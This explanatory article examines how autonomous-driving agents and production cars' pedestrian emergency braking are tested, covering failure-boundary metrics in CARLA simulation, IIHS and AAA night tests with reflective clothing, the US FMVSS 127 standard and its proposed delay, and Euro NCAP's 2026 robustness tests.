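One remedy is to rank the rules instead of multiplying penalties. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives each broken rule a weight of 2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* is the number of rules with lower priority. If the only two rules are to avoid collisions and, at lower priority, to make progress, a stop gets a penalty of 1 and a collision gets at least 2, so stopping always scores better than forcing a way through and colliding. But the penalty for stopping is the same whether or not the gap was passable, so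 the tester still needs the label to know if stopping was right.

### Commitment, competence and the crossing of one half

Bulat and colleagues record whether the car attempted the gap and whether it got through without touching anything. From these records they estimate commitment, the probability that an agent attempts a gap of a given width, and competence, the probability that it passes without contact. If an agent attempts a gap in all three runs and scrapes a parked car in one, its estimated commitment is 3/3 and its competence 2/3.

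An agent can have one failure boundary where its commitment crosses one half and another where its competence does. With three runs per width, the raw results can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To locate the crossing more finely, the researchers fit a smooth logistic curve,

*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*x* − *b*)</sup>),

where *x* is the width, *b* the boundary and *k* the steepness. When *x* equals *b*, the exponent is zero and *P* is 1/2. With a boundary of 2.8 metres and a steepness of 10 per metre, for example, *P* is 0.88 at 3.0 metres and 0.12 at 2.6 metres. For a factor that makes the task harder as it grows, such as how far an object sticks out into the lane, the sign of the exponent flips.

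The fit doesn't work when an agent fails every run up to one width and passes every run from the next width upwards, because a steeper curve always fits better and any boundary between the two widths fits equally well. In that case, the researchers report the two widths as a bracket and take the midpoint as the boundary. The expert's behaviour changed between 3.02 and 3.26 metres, which puts its boundary at 3.14 metres.

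A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of each fitted boundary. A program draws a new set of runs at random from the original runs at each width, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. After many rounds, the spread of the fitted boundaries gives a 95% interval.

| Agent | Commitment boundary | Competence boundary | Stops at blocked widths, out of 12 | Driving score at blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
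| Expert (rule-based) | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 (camera, lidar, radar) | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| TransFuser++ (camera, lidar) | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD (six cameras) | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | Attempts every width | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo (one camera) | Attempts every width | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

When a gap falls between an agent's two boundaries, the agent usually attempts it but usually cannot pass cleanly. This range is 32 centimetres wide for HiP-AD and only 2 centimetres wide for TFv6. However, the interval around the latter agent's commitment boundary runs from 2.59 to 3.06 metres, so TFv6's range may not be that narrow.

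The seventh agent, PlanT 2.0, is a learned planner that receives the true positions of objects instead of sensor data. Bulat and colleagues tested three trained versions of it. One stopped in 3 of its 12 runs at blocked widths, and the other two never stopped. The version that stopped also drove through the 2.07-metre gap three times without contact. That gap is wider than the car but narrower than the 2.30-metre minimum, so "blocked" includes gaps that the car can fit through but that are too tight to be prudent.

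A boundary measured with one kind of obstacle may not hold for another. In a second family of tests, street barriers and a vending machine left gaps ranging from 3.06 down to 2.32 metres. SimLingo passed cleanly down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any agent, although it had needed 3.38 metres between the parked cars. HiP-AD had passed cleanly through the narrowest gaps between parked cars of any agent with sensors, but here it needed the widest gap, 2.85 metres.

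The pass rule was also lenient because it required only that the car avoid contact. Of the 42 clean passes by TFv6, TransFuser++ and BridgeDrive in this second family, 15 cleared a barrier by less than the 13 centimetres allowed for a mirror, so a real car might have lost a mirror. Requiring a minimum clearance would move these boundaries to wider gaps.

### Decision accuracy

To compare what an agent did with what it should have done, Bulat and colleagues define

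decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable runs with a clean pass + share of blocked runs with a stop).

An agent can score above 0.5 only if its decisions depend on the width of the gap. An agent that always stops gets every blocked run right and every passable run wrong, so it scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5. An agent that always goes scores ½ × (*c* + 0), where *c* is its share of clean passes. This is at most 0.5, since *c* cannot exceed 1. An agent that randomly attempts a fraction *q* of all gaps, whatever their width, scores ½ × (*q* + 1 − *q*) = 0.5 if it never scrapes anything at a passable one.

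Averaging the two shares matters because the parked-car family has 24 passable runs per agent and only 12 blocked ones. If every run counted equally, an agent that always went could be right 67% of the time. Excessive caution also lowers the score. TFv6 stopped at every blocked width but also in 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths, so its decision accuracy in this family is at most ½ × (16/24 + 12/12) = 0.83.

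The overall figures average three families. In two of them, the car turns left across oncoming traffic, and the factor is the time gap between the oncoming cars. One family varies the gap by changing the traffic's speed, and the other by changing its spacing. Simulated traffic bunches up and stretches out, so testers cannot label the gaps in advance and instead apply a timing rule to the recorded traffic afterwards. A gap counts as usable if a car could cross from a standstill with half a second to spare. If even a car already rolling could not cross with that margin, the right decision is to wait. Gaps that only a rolling car could use do not count towards the score.

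| Agent | Average driving score | Decision accuracy (95% interval) | Waits when the gap is too short, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 79.8 | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 13 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 (0.53–0.68) | 6 |
| PlanT 2.0, three versions | 70.4 to 72.6 | 0.47 to 0.56 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 (0.41–0.57) | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 (0.39–0.49) | 0 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 (0.19–0.36) | 0 |
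| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 (0.18–0.35) | 3 |

TFv6 has the highest driving score and the highest decision accuracy of the learned agents, and is the only one whose interval lies entirely above 0.5. The other learned agents rank differently on the two measures. Only TFv6 and one version of PlanT 2.0 have higher driving scores than BridgeDrive, but BridgeDrive has the lowest decision accuracy. TransFuser++ has the lowest driving score even though it stopped at every blocked width.

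TransFuser++ and HiP-AD together stopped in 23 of their 24 runs at widths where parked cars blocked the way, but neither ever waited for a gap in moving traffic. Even the expert waited for one less than half the time.

The labels depend on the chosen safety margins, so Bulat and colleagues recalculated the scores with timing margins from zero to one second. They also recalculated them with the 2.07-metre gap counted as passable. The expert stayed first, TFv6 second, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive last, while the agents in the middle changed order. The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly secure, at least for these three families.

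Decision accuracy can also be misleading, because it can rise even when a robot stops at fewer blocked gaps. This happened in a parallel test of a warehouse robot, whose original software had a decision accuracy of 0.34 across three families of narrowing aisles. After further training on two of the families, one version scored 0.50. It passed every passable gap cleanly but no longer stopped at any blocked one. In the family left out of training, its clean passes rose from 11 of 35 to all 35, while its stops at blocked gaps fell from 15 of 15 to none. A developer should therefore always check the results for passable and blocked gaps separately.

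### Changing only the object beside the road

A narrow gap tests judgement of width, planning and steering together. The family of tests that comes closest to isolating perception keeps the gap fixed and changes the object. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects beside the road one at a time, including a mailbox, a traffic cone, a trampoline, a dog house and a barbecue grill. Each object stuck out half a metre into the lane and left about 8 metres free. Six agents drove past each object three times.

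Only two of the 14 objects, a vending machine and a plastic chair, made a difference to any agent. TFv6 stopped for each of them in two of three runs, despite the 8 metres of open road, and passed the other 12. BridgeDrive got past the vending machine too late to count in two of three runs. TransFuser++, SimLingo, HiP-AD and the expert passed all 14 objects in every run.

TFv6 stopped in only four of 42 runs, but those four stops involved just two of the 14 objects. If the stops fell at random among the runs, the chance of their involving only two objects would be about 1.2%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the calculation treats the runs as independent and tests a pattern chosen after seeing the results. Bulat and colleagues rightly say that they need more runs to confirm the effect.

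TFv6 sometimes stopped for a vending machine that it could easily have passed, but it drove into the machine in all 36 runs of the family where there was much less room and passing required careful steering. So if the effect is real, it is not simply a tendency to stop for vending machines.

This family narrows down the cause but does not fully isolate it. The objects stick out equally far, but they differ in height, shape and surface as well as in kind. TFv6 might have misjudged the chair's position, or it might have located the chair correctly and still planned to stop. PlanT 2.0 was not tested on this family, but it would have been a useful control because it receives positions directly and cannot misread an object's appearance.

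The clean passes are also hard to interpret. A car can pass a test without having to adapt its behaviour, which Li and colleagues call false acceptance. An agent whose usual path happened to clear the half-metre obstruction could have passed all 14 objects without detecting any of them. Comparing these runs with runs on the same road with no object present would show whether the agents changed course.

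### What three runs can show

Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical up to a collision and diverged only afterwards, so at least in this case, the randomness did not affect whether the crash occurred. Bulat and colleagues nevertheless treat every run as an independent draw, including runs with different seeds.

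Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent run. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A failure rate is compatible with a clean record, at one-sided 95% confidence, as long as this chance is at least 5%. The highest such rate is

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For three runs, this is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.63. An agent that fails 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing three times in a row.

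| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Koopman and Wagner's estimate of 401 million crash-free miles uses the same arithmetic. If the three runs are more alike than independent runs would be, they provide even less information. The expert's boundary between the parked cars was identical for all three seeds, which could mean that the expert's behaviour is very stable or that the seeds barely changed the scene.

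The bootstrap does not capture this uncertainty. If an agent passed all three runs at a width, every redraw from those runs also contains three passes. One version of PlanT 2.0 passed cleanly in every passable run and never stopped, so its published interval for decision accuracy runs from 0.50 to 0.50. The interval has zero width because the runs all agreed, but the true value is still uncertain.

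The expert passed all three runs at 3.26 metres, but an agent with a pass rate of one half would do so one time in eight, so the true boundary could lie above the bracket. Results at the neighbouring width help, since an agent with a pass rate of one half or less at both widths would pass all six runs at most one time in 64. But combining the widths assumes that a wider gap is never harder.

Testing the seven agents took about 220 hours on one graphics processor. Going from 3 runs per level to 59, enough to lower the highest failure rate compatible with no observed failures to 5%, would take around 4,300 hours. Concentrating the extra runs near each boundary would take less time and locate the boundary better, but would do little to show that an agent is reliable at the easy levels.

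### When the easier case is the one that fails

A single boundary makes sense only if an agent that passes at one difficulty level also passes at every easier level. Fitting the logistic curve assumes this, because the curve can only rise or only fall.

Some testers use the assumption to run fewer tests. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) examined situations such as a car waiting to merge onto a main road. The room available depends on how far away the next car on the main road is and how much free road lies beyond the merging point. Any manoeuvre that is safe with little room should be safe with more. A sensible autopilot that passes the tightest feasible case should therefore pass all the roomier ones, so the tester can skip them.

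The researchers ran the cases with more free road anyway, and Apollo did not follow the pattern. With the approaching car 90 metres away, it merged safely when it had 5 to 30 metres of free road ahead, but waited when it had 35 to 85 metres. With 90 metres or more, it pulled out just as the other car reached the merging point, causing a side collision.

If the testers had assumed that the pass at 5 metres guaranteed a pass in every case with at least as much room in both directions, they would have skipped 143 tests in their grid. Those tests included all eight of Apollo's crashes in 1,002 merging tests. The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of the other vehicles, so perception errors did not cause the crashes.

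The ordering is less clear-cut than it looks, though. An autopilot also drove the approaching car, and its speed depended partly on how much free road it had ahead. A longer free stretch may have brought that car to the merging point sooner, which would have made the case harder in one respect and easier in another. Apollo could still have avoided the crash by waiting, so the failure is real. But a tester has to check that changing a factor makes the whole situation easier, not just the part that the factor describes.

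Li and colleagues later tested eight autopilots and counted crashes and other safety failures that occurred in easier cases after a pass in a harder one. Three of the four autopilots built from separate modules had none. The fourth, Apollo, had them in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. All four autopilots built around a single neural network had them in one or two types of scenario, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3%. Ordering cases by difficulty is therefore a reasonable guide to where failures are likely, but these rates are too high for a pass in a hard case to replace testing the easier ones.

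In the boundary tests too, learned agents did not always do worse as the levels got harder. In one family of tests, a vending machine and two bins stuck out further into an otherwise open road at each harder level. TFv6 stopped in 20 of 36 runs, including some at the easiest levels, where nothing intruded into the lane. It passed cleanly in every run only at the hardest level, where the intrusion was 1.09 metres.

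In the left turns where the speed of the traffic varied, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo crashed at long gaps as well as short ones. The fitted competence boundary for SimLingo was 5.23 seconds, with an interval from 2.77 to 7.91. An interval this wide is a reason to doubt the boundary, and it is better to report the results at each level without giving one. The expected order of difficulty can also fail because of perception. For example, reflective clothing helps people see a pedestrian at night but can make an automatic braking system less likely to respond.

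### Detecting an obstacle and responding to it

For most of these agents, a boundary cannot show whether perception or planning failed. Repeating the drive with the true object list helps with a modular system like Apollo, but a network that goes from camera images to a planned path doesn't depend on an object list to drive. Some of these networks draw boxes around objects as a side task, but a correct box doesn't mean the planned path takes the object into account.

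In Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that TransFuser++ detected a vehicle completely blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed and hit it. Other failures involved detection errors. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often missed or misclassified compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles, but responded better to upright ones such as deer and zebras.

Readers can misjudge the cause of a failure from scores alone. When stop signs carried altered textures such as snow or stickers, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counted as an infraction.

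Planning problems can be large even when an agent knows where objects are. PlanT 2.0 received the true positions of objects, yet its success rate fell by 31.8% on the unfamiliar routes, more than that of any agent with sensors. Its developers, Gerstenecker and colleagues, had already found part of the reason by editing its input. When they moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still swerved as if the site were in its way. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, it planned to drive straight into the sign. It had learned to respond to the cones because they came with every construction site in training.

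The sensor-based agents may have similar habits, since most CARLA training scenes follow a few fixed patterns. Neither the 22.8% average drop in Fail2Drive nor a low decision accuracy therefore measures how often perception fails.

All the driving boundaries also come from this one simulator, in which the learned agents were trained. They show how research agents compare under the same conditions, and Bulat and colleagues do not claim that a real car's behaviour would change at the same widths. Testers could check this for the parked cars fairly cheaply on a test track with soft dummy vehicles, because the only factor is a distance they can measure with a tape.

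## Braking for a pedestrian at night

Track tests of production cars provide evidence that reflective clothing can stop a car from braking for a pedestrian. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three cars towards an adult dummy crossing a dark road, and varied its clothes and the street lighting. Two of the three cars never slowed down when the dummy wore reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers that also rates new cars.

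### Thirteen conditions and 167 runs

The cars were a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models. Each detects pedestrians with one or more forward-facing cameras, and two also use radar. The cars approached at 40 km/h. The dummy started from the near side of the road in half the set-ups and from the far side in the other half. If the car did not brake, it would hit the dummy at a point a quarter of the way across the car's width.

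The dummy wore white clothes, plain black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or 3-centimetre reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The reflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks bright to a driver whose headlights are on it. Light towers set the average light level at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux for crossings.

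Four outfits and three lighting levels made 12 conditions, all with low beams. A thirteenth condition used high beams, with the dummy in black and no road lighting. Running each condition from both sides of the road gave 26 set-ups per car.

Kidd and Spivey allowed up to three runs per set-up. They stopped early if the car showed a pattern of not responding, if two runs in a row reduced its speed by no more than 3 km/h, or if two in a row reduced it by at least 37 km/h. They ran the Honda 55 times, the Mazda 59 and the Subaru 53, an average of four or five runs per car in each of the 13 conditions. Stopping after two matching runs saves time, but a car that brakes fully on half its runs and not at all on the rest would still have a 50% chance of matching results in its first two runs.

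### Speed at impact

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2% (one collision). The table shows the average speed reductions that IIHS published in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The figures in brackets are the impact speeds these averages imply, in km/h.

| Outfit | Road lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
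|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | 0% (40) | 30% (28) | 100% (0) |
| Black | 10 lux | 9% (36) | 31% (28) | 100% (0) |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% (24) | 84% (6) | 100% (0) |
| Black, high beams | None | 40% (24) | 68% (13) | 100% (0) |
| Reflective jacket | None | 0% (40) | 53% (19) | 100% (0) |
| Reflective jacket | 10 lux | 0% (40) | 58% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% (40) | 62% (15) | 100% (0) |
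| Reflective strips | None | 0% (40) | 0% (40) | 100% (0) |
| Reflective strips | 10 lux | 0% (40) | 0% (40) | 82% (7) |
| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% (40) | 0% (40) | 100% (0) |
| White | None | 0% (40) | 38% (25) | 100% (0) |
| White | 10 lux | 95% (2) | 33% (27) | 100% (0) |
| White | 20 lux | 62% (15) | 32% (27) | 100% (0) |

A collision at reduced speed does much less harm, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. If braking removes a share *r* of the speed, the share of energy left is

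(1 − *r*)².

A 30% speed reduction slows a car from 40 to 28 km/h and leaves it with 49% of its kinetic energy (0.7²). The Mazda's 84% reduction leaves less than 3%. If only collisions are counted, both results are failures, the same as an impact at full speed.

An average speed reduction can make the outcome look milder than it was. If every run matched the Honda's 39% average for black clothing at 20 lux, the car would hit the pedestrian at 24 km/h with 37% of its initial kinetic energy. But if the car stopped completely in two runs out of five and did not brake in the other three, the average speed reduction would be 40%, while the average energy left would be 60%.

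The Honda's braking seems to have been close to all or nothing. It avoided the dummy in about 9 of 55 runs, and those complete stops account for 16 percentage points of its 22% average speed reduction. The Mazda had a higher average reduction of 41% but avoided the dummy in only about 7 of 59 runs, so most of its reduction came from runs in which it braked too late or too weakly to avoid the dummy.

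The published averages suggest that the Subaru barely slowed in its one collision, although IIHS describes it as slowing by more than 80%. Two runs in each of 26 set-ups make 52, so the 53rd was probably an extra run in the set-up where the collision happened. That would give five runs with strips at 10 lux, four of them complete stops. For the five to average 82%, the car must have slowed by only about 10% in the other run, hitting the dummy at around 36 km/h. The Subaru's overall average of 98% supports this, since a single run with an 80% reduction would have left it above 99%. The Subaru still performed far better than the other two cars.

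### Why the strips were a surprise

Strips on the joints and limbs help people see pedestrians because they show the movement of walking, which drivers recognise quickly even when the rest of the body is dark. Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips for this reason. Kidd and Spivey had expected that brighter clothing might also help camera-based braking, but noted that it could distort the human outline the software is designed to detect.

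The comparison with plain black clothing is clearest for the Mazda. It slowed for the dummy in black at every lighting level, by 84% at 20 lux, but did not slow at any level when strips were added. The stopping rule implies about 12 runs with strips per car. By the arithmetic for repeated runs, 12 runs without a response are compatible with a response rate of up to 22%, so the strips probably made braking rare but may not have prevented it entirely.

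For the Honda, the evidence about strips comes from the lit crossing, where at 10 lux it lost 95% of its speed for white clothing and none for the jacket or the strips. The runs without road lighting give no evidence about the strips, because with low beams the Honda did not slow for black clothing either.

More light did not always help. The Honda slowed less for a pedestrian in white at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda's response to white clothing declined slightly as the light increased. These could be further cases where an easier condition produces a worse result, but with so few runs, one or two missed responses would be enough to explain the Honda's drop. The Mazda's improvement for black clothing, from 31% at 10 lux to 84% at 20, is easier to believe because the car also slowed much more with high beams.

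### Possible causes

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate fragments instead of one human figure. The Mazda's results fit this explanation: it slowed by more than half for the jacket, which forms one continuous bright area, but not at all for the strips. The Honda's results fit less well, since it did not respond to the jacket either.

They also raise the possibility that the sensors are inadequate. Reflective material returns so much of the headlights' beam that a camera might record bright patches without detail. Nobody outside the companies can check this without the camera images.

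A third suggestion is that testing with dummies built to a common specification may encourage carmakers to design software around that dummy's appearance. In the standard IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night test, and the Forester the top rating of "superior"; IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. A good result with one outfit did not guarantee a good result with others. But unfamiliar clothes cannot explain all of the CR-V's failures, because it also failed to slow for black clothing, which is close to the standard outfit, with low beams and no road lighting.

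The Forester's results show that a production car can respond to a pedestrian in each of the four outfits. The three cars differ in both sensors and software, so the results do not identify which part of the Forester's design accounts for the difference.

Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) reports that Honda said it would analyse the results of the "non-standard" testing to improve future models. Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with particular attention to pedestrians at night. The outfits were indeed not part of the standard test, but people wear reflective clothing on real roads. Kidd told Streetsblog USA that governments should continue to recommend reflective clothing because it helps drivers see pedestrians.

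### A missed pedestrian or a decision not to brake

Kidd and Spivey measured the cars' speed and position from outside the braking software, so their data cannot show whether a car that did not brake had failed to detect the dummy or had detected it and not responded.

A later report by the American Automobile Association (AAA), *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), gives a partial answer because it records warnings and braking separately. Testers drove four 2024 and 2025 models at 40 km/h towards a crossing dummy, by day and by night. The dummy wore either its standard clothes or real high-visibility workwear, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. Each car made five runs per condition. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting.

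| Car, at night | Standard clothes: warned | Standard clothes: avoided dummy | Workwear: warned | Workwear: avoided dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The four cars together avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs in standard clothes and 13 of 20 in workwear. These totals are similar, but the Accord went from three warnings to none and hit the dummy at full speed every time. The Accord's result is weak evidence by itself, because if its three warnings had fallen at random among the ten runs, all three would have fallen in the standard-clothes runs about 8% of the time. The evidence is stronger because the CR-V, another Honda, had also failed to respond to a dummy in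 reflective clothing.

By day, the Accord warned, braked and avoided the dummy in all five workwear runs. The failure therefore required darkness or the reflection of the headlights, not just the workwear. The failure also counts against Kidd and Spivey's hope that strips would cause no trouble on brighter clothing, at least for this car.

The absence of any warning makes a missed detection more likely but doesn't prove one, because the software also has to decide when to warn. By contrast, in daylight with the dummy in standard clothes, the Tesla warned the driver in all five runs, more than two seconds before the expected impact, but never applied emergency braking. The test driver released the accelerator after each warning, and the electric motor's regenerative braking slowed the car enough to avoid the dummy in three runs. In the other two, the car hit it at about 26 km/h. AAA describes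 regenerative braking as sufficient in this condition, but that is true of only the three runs without a collision. The car had detected something in all five runs, so a complete failure to detect the dummy cannot explain the lack of emergency braking.

A car can also pass the test by a small margin. In four daytime runs with the dummy in workwear, the Tesla avoided it by only 4 to 10 centimetres. The Camry stayed at least 1.3 metres away in every condition.

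AAA tested different models than Kidd and Spivey did, so its results do not show whether the Honda CR-V or the Mazda CX-5 has improved. But they do show general progress, because when AAA ran the night test in 2019 on earlier versions of the same four models, none of them warned or braked in any of 16 runs.

### Track results and real crashes

Crash records show a broadly similar pattern at night. An earlier IIHS analysis, which Kidd and Spivey cite, found that pedestrian AEB reduces the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on unlit roads at night.

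The 27% cannot be applied to deaths, because nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, where the system helps least. Some of those crashes happen on lit roads, where AEB may help more, but neither figure shows how much more.

The track results also suggest that a negligible average effect could hide large differences between cars. With the dummy dressed in black, low beams on and no street lighting, the Subaru stopped every time and the Honda never slowed. A crash rate also doesn't reflect partial braking. If the Mazda hits someone at 28 km/h instead of 40, the police still record a crash, even though the car has lost about half its kinetic energy.

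Headlights are probably part of the reason automatic braking works less well at night. In *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. They estimated that an average system can brake in time at speeds below 67 km/h by day or with high beams at night, but only below 49 km/h with low beams, which is slower than the traffic on many unlit roads.

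Those limits are optimistic because the analysis left out runs in which AEB did not activate. The 49 km/h limit is therefore consistent with the Honda's and Mazda's many collisions at 40 km/h.

The crash figures come from a study published in 2022, before any of the cars in the two track tests went on sale. Newer cars may do better on dark roads, as the improvement since 2019 suggests. The track tests cannot show how many crashes that improvement prevents, because they used one speed and a few chosen conditions. The crash figures also do not separate pedestrians by clothing, so the number of people hit because a car did not respond to reflective strips is unknown.

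### What the US braking standard tests in the dark

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) will require new light vehicles in the United States to have automatic emergency braking (AEB) that responds to vehicles and pedestrians. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024 under a 2021 law. The legal text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets six pedestrian scenarios, three of which testers also run in the dark.

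| Scenario | Car's speed | Also in the dark? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right, impact point halfway across the car | 10–60 km/h | Yes |
| Adult crosses from the right, impact point a quarter of the way across | 10–60 km/h | No |
| Adult crosses from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | No |
| Child crosses from behind parked vehicles on the right | 10–50 km/h | No |
| Adult stands in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Yes |
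| Adult walks ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Yes |

Testers run the dark scenarios with both low and high beams. The car must warn the driver and not touch the dummy. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues estimate that, with low beams, an average current system can avoid a pedestrian only up to 49 km/h. The crossing test goes up to 60 km/h, at which a car has 50% more kinetic energy to lose than at 49.

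The standard would probably have exposed the Honda's and Mazda's weakness with plain black clothing, but it would not have tested the reflective strips, because it specifies one adult dummy and does not require testers to vary the dummy's clothes. It also leaves out street lighting. A dark test requires no more than 0.2 lux of ambient light and a daylight test at least 2,000, so the 10 and 20 lux in the IIHS study fall between the two. The standard also excludes rain, fog, wet roads and dirty sensors.

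False alarms get less attention than missed pedestrians. Two scenarios test for them, one with a steel plate on the road and the other with a gap between two parked vehicles, and the car must not brake hard in either. Both take place in daylight, so neither tests whether a car that brakes readily for pedestrians in the dark also brakes in the dark when the road is clear.

Carmakers objected mainly to the no-contact rule. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, pointed out that even the best vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 tests of braking for other cars had made contact in at least one run of the hardest condition. Petitioners asked the agency to permit contact at up to 10 km/h, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five out of seven runs. NHTSA rejected both requests in its reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems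 for Light Vehicles* (2024), and argued that the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology.

The pass rule strongly affects whether a car passes. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten would pass 97% of the time if it had to avoid contact in at least five of seven runs, but only 48% of the time if it had to avoid contact in all seven. A car that hits the dummy in half its runs would still pass the more lenient test 23% of the time. The carmakers were right that variation makes the strict rule hard to meet, but the variation also endangers pedestrians, because a car that avoids the dummy in most runs can still hit a person.

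### A proposed delay to 2031

The Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the standard. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing an amendment.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the extension were final.

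The agency based the delay on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier, the agency had cited rapid progress as evidence that carmakers could meet the 2029 deadline. It noted, for example, that the share of vehicles avoiding a stationary car in every run at 70 km/h had risen from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. That increase was good evidence of progress in braking for cars, but little evidence of progress in braking for pedestrians in the dark.

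Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, partly because 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. This is a weak argument against the agency's reason for the delay, since the Honda and the Mazda also had AEB. The low-light results support the agency's view that many cars are not ready, but they also show why the requirement is needed. The Subaru and Camry results suggest that reliable braking in the dark is possible, at least at 40 km/h.

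The agency is also asking for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking, so the no-contact rule could change. The other amendments it has announced concern speed tolerances and malfunction detection. They do not include Kidd and Spivey's recommendation that testers vary the dummy's clothing, but in Europe the rating body Euro NCAP has introduced robustness tests for 2026 that vary its standard scenarios.

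## Euro NCAP's 2026 robustness tests

Euro NCAP rates new cars with up to five stars, and since 2014 its ratings have covered automatic emergency braking. For years, each braking test used a few fixed speeds and positions that carmakers knew in advance. A system could do well under those conditions but worse when they changed slightly, much as MATLAB's lane-keeping function passed 40 scenarios based on Euro NCAP's tests and then failed on a transformed scene. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has varied its tests to see how well cars perform when conditions change.

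### Tuning a car to the test

Euro NCAP suspects that some carmakers tuned their systems to its fixed tests. Its technical manager for driver assistance, Adriano Palao, says in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* that some were "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests", while others developed theirs for real roads. As evidence, Palao says that moving the car slightly to one side, or parking another car next to the target, could greatly change the result. That shows the systems were fragile, but a system can be fragile without anyone having tuned it to the test.

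Such fragility is hard to notice on a bare test track. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) still requires a dry surface, visibility of more than 1 kilometre and a plain background for its standard tests. Testers may not drive towards the sun, and nothing that might disturb the sensors may stand within 5 metres of the car's path unless the scenario includes it.

In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues examined 140 real crashes, mostly in Germany and Sweden, in which a car driving straight ahead hit a pedestrian crossing its path. Crashes of this type make up 52% to 69% of the car-to-pedestrian crashes in their German and Swedish data. Posts, fences, bins or similar objects were present at 124 of the 140 sites. In 67 of the crashes, something at least partly hid the pedestrian just before the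 impact.

### How the points divide

The frontal-collision tests, which include all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios, carry 60 points in the new scheme.

| Part | What it varies | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard range | Speed and the point of impact, within ordinary limits | 48 |
| Extended range | The same factors, at higher speeds or with less overlap between car and target | 6 |
| Robustness layers | One further change, for example to the target's movement, the roadside or the weather | 6 |

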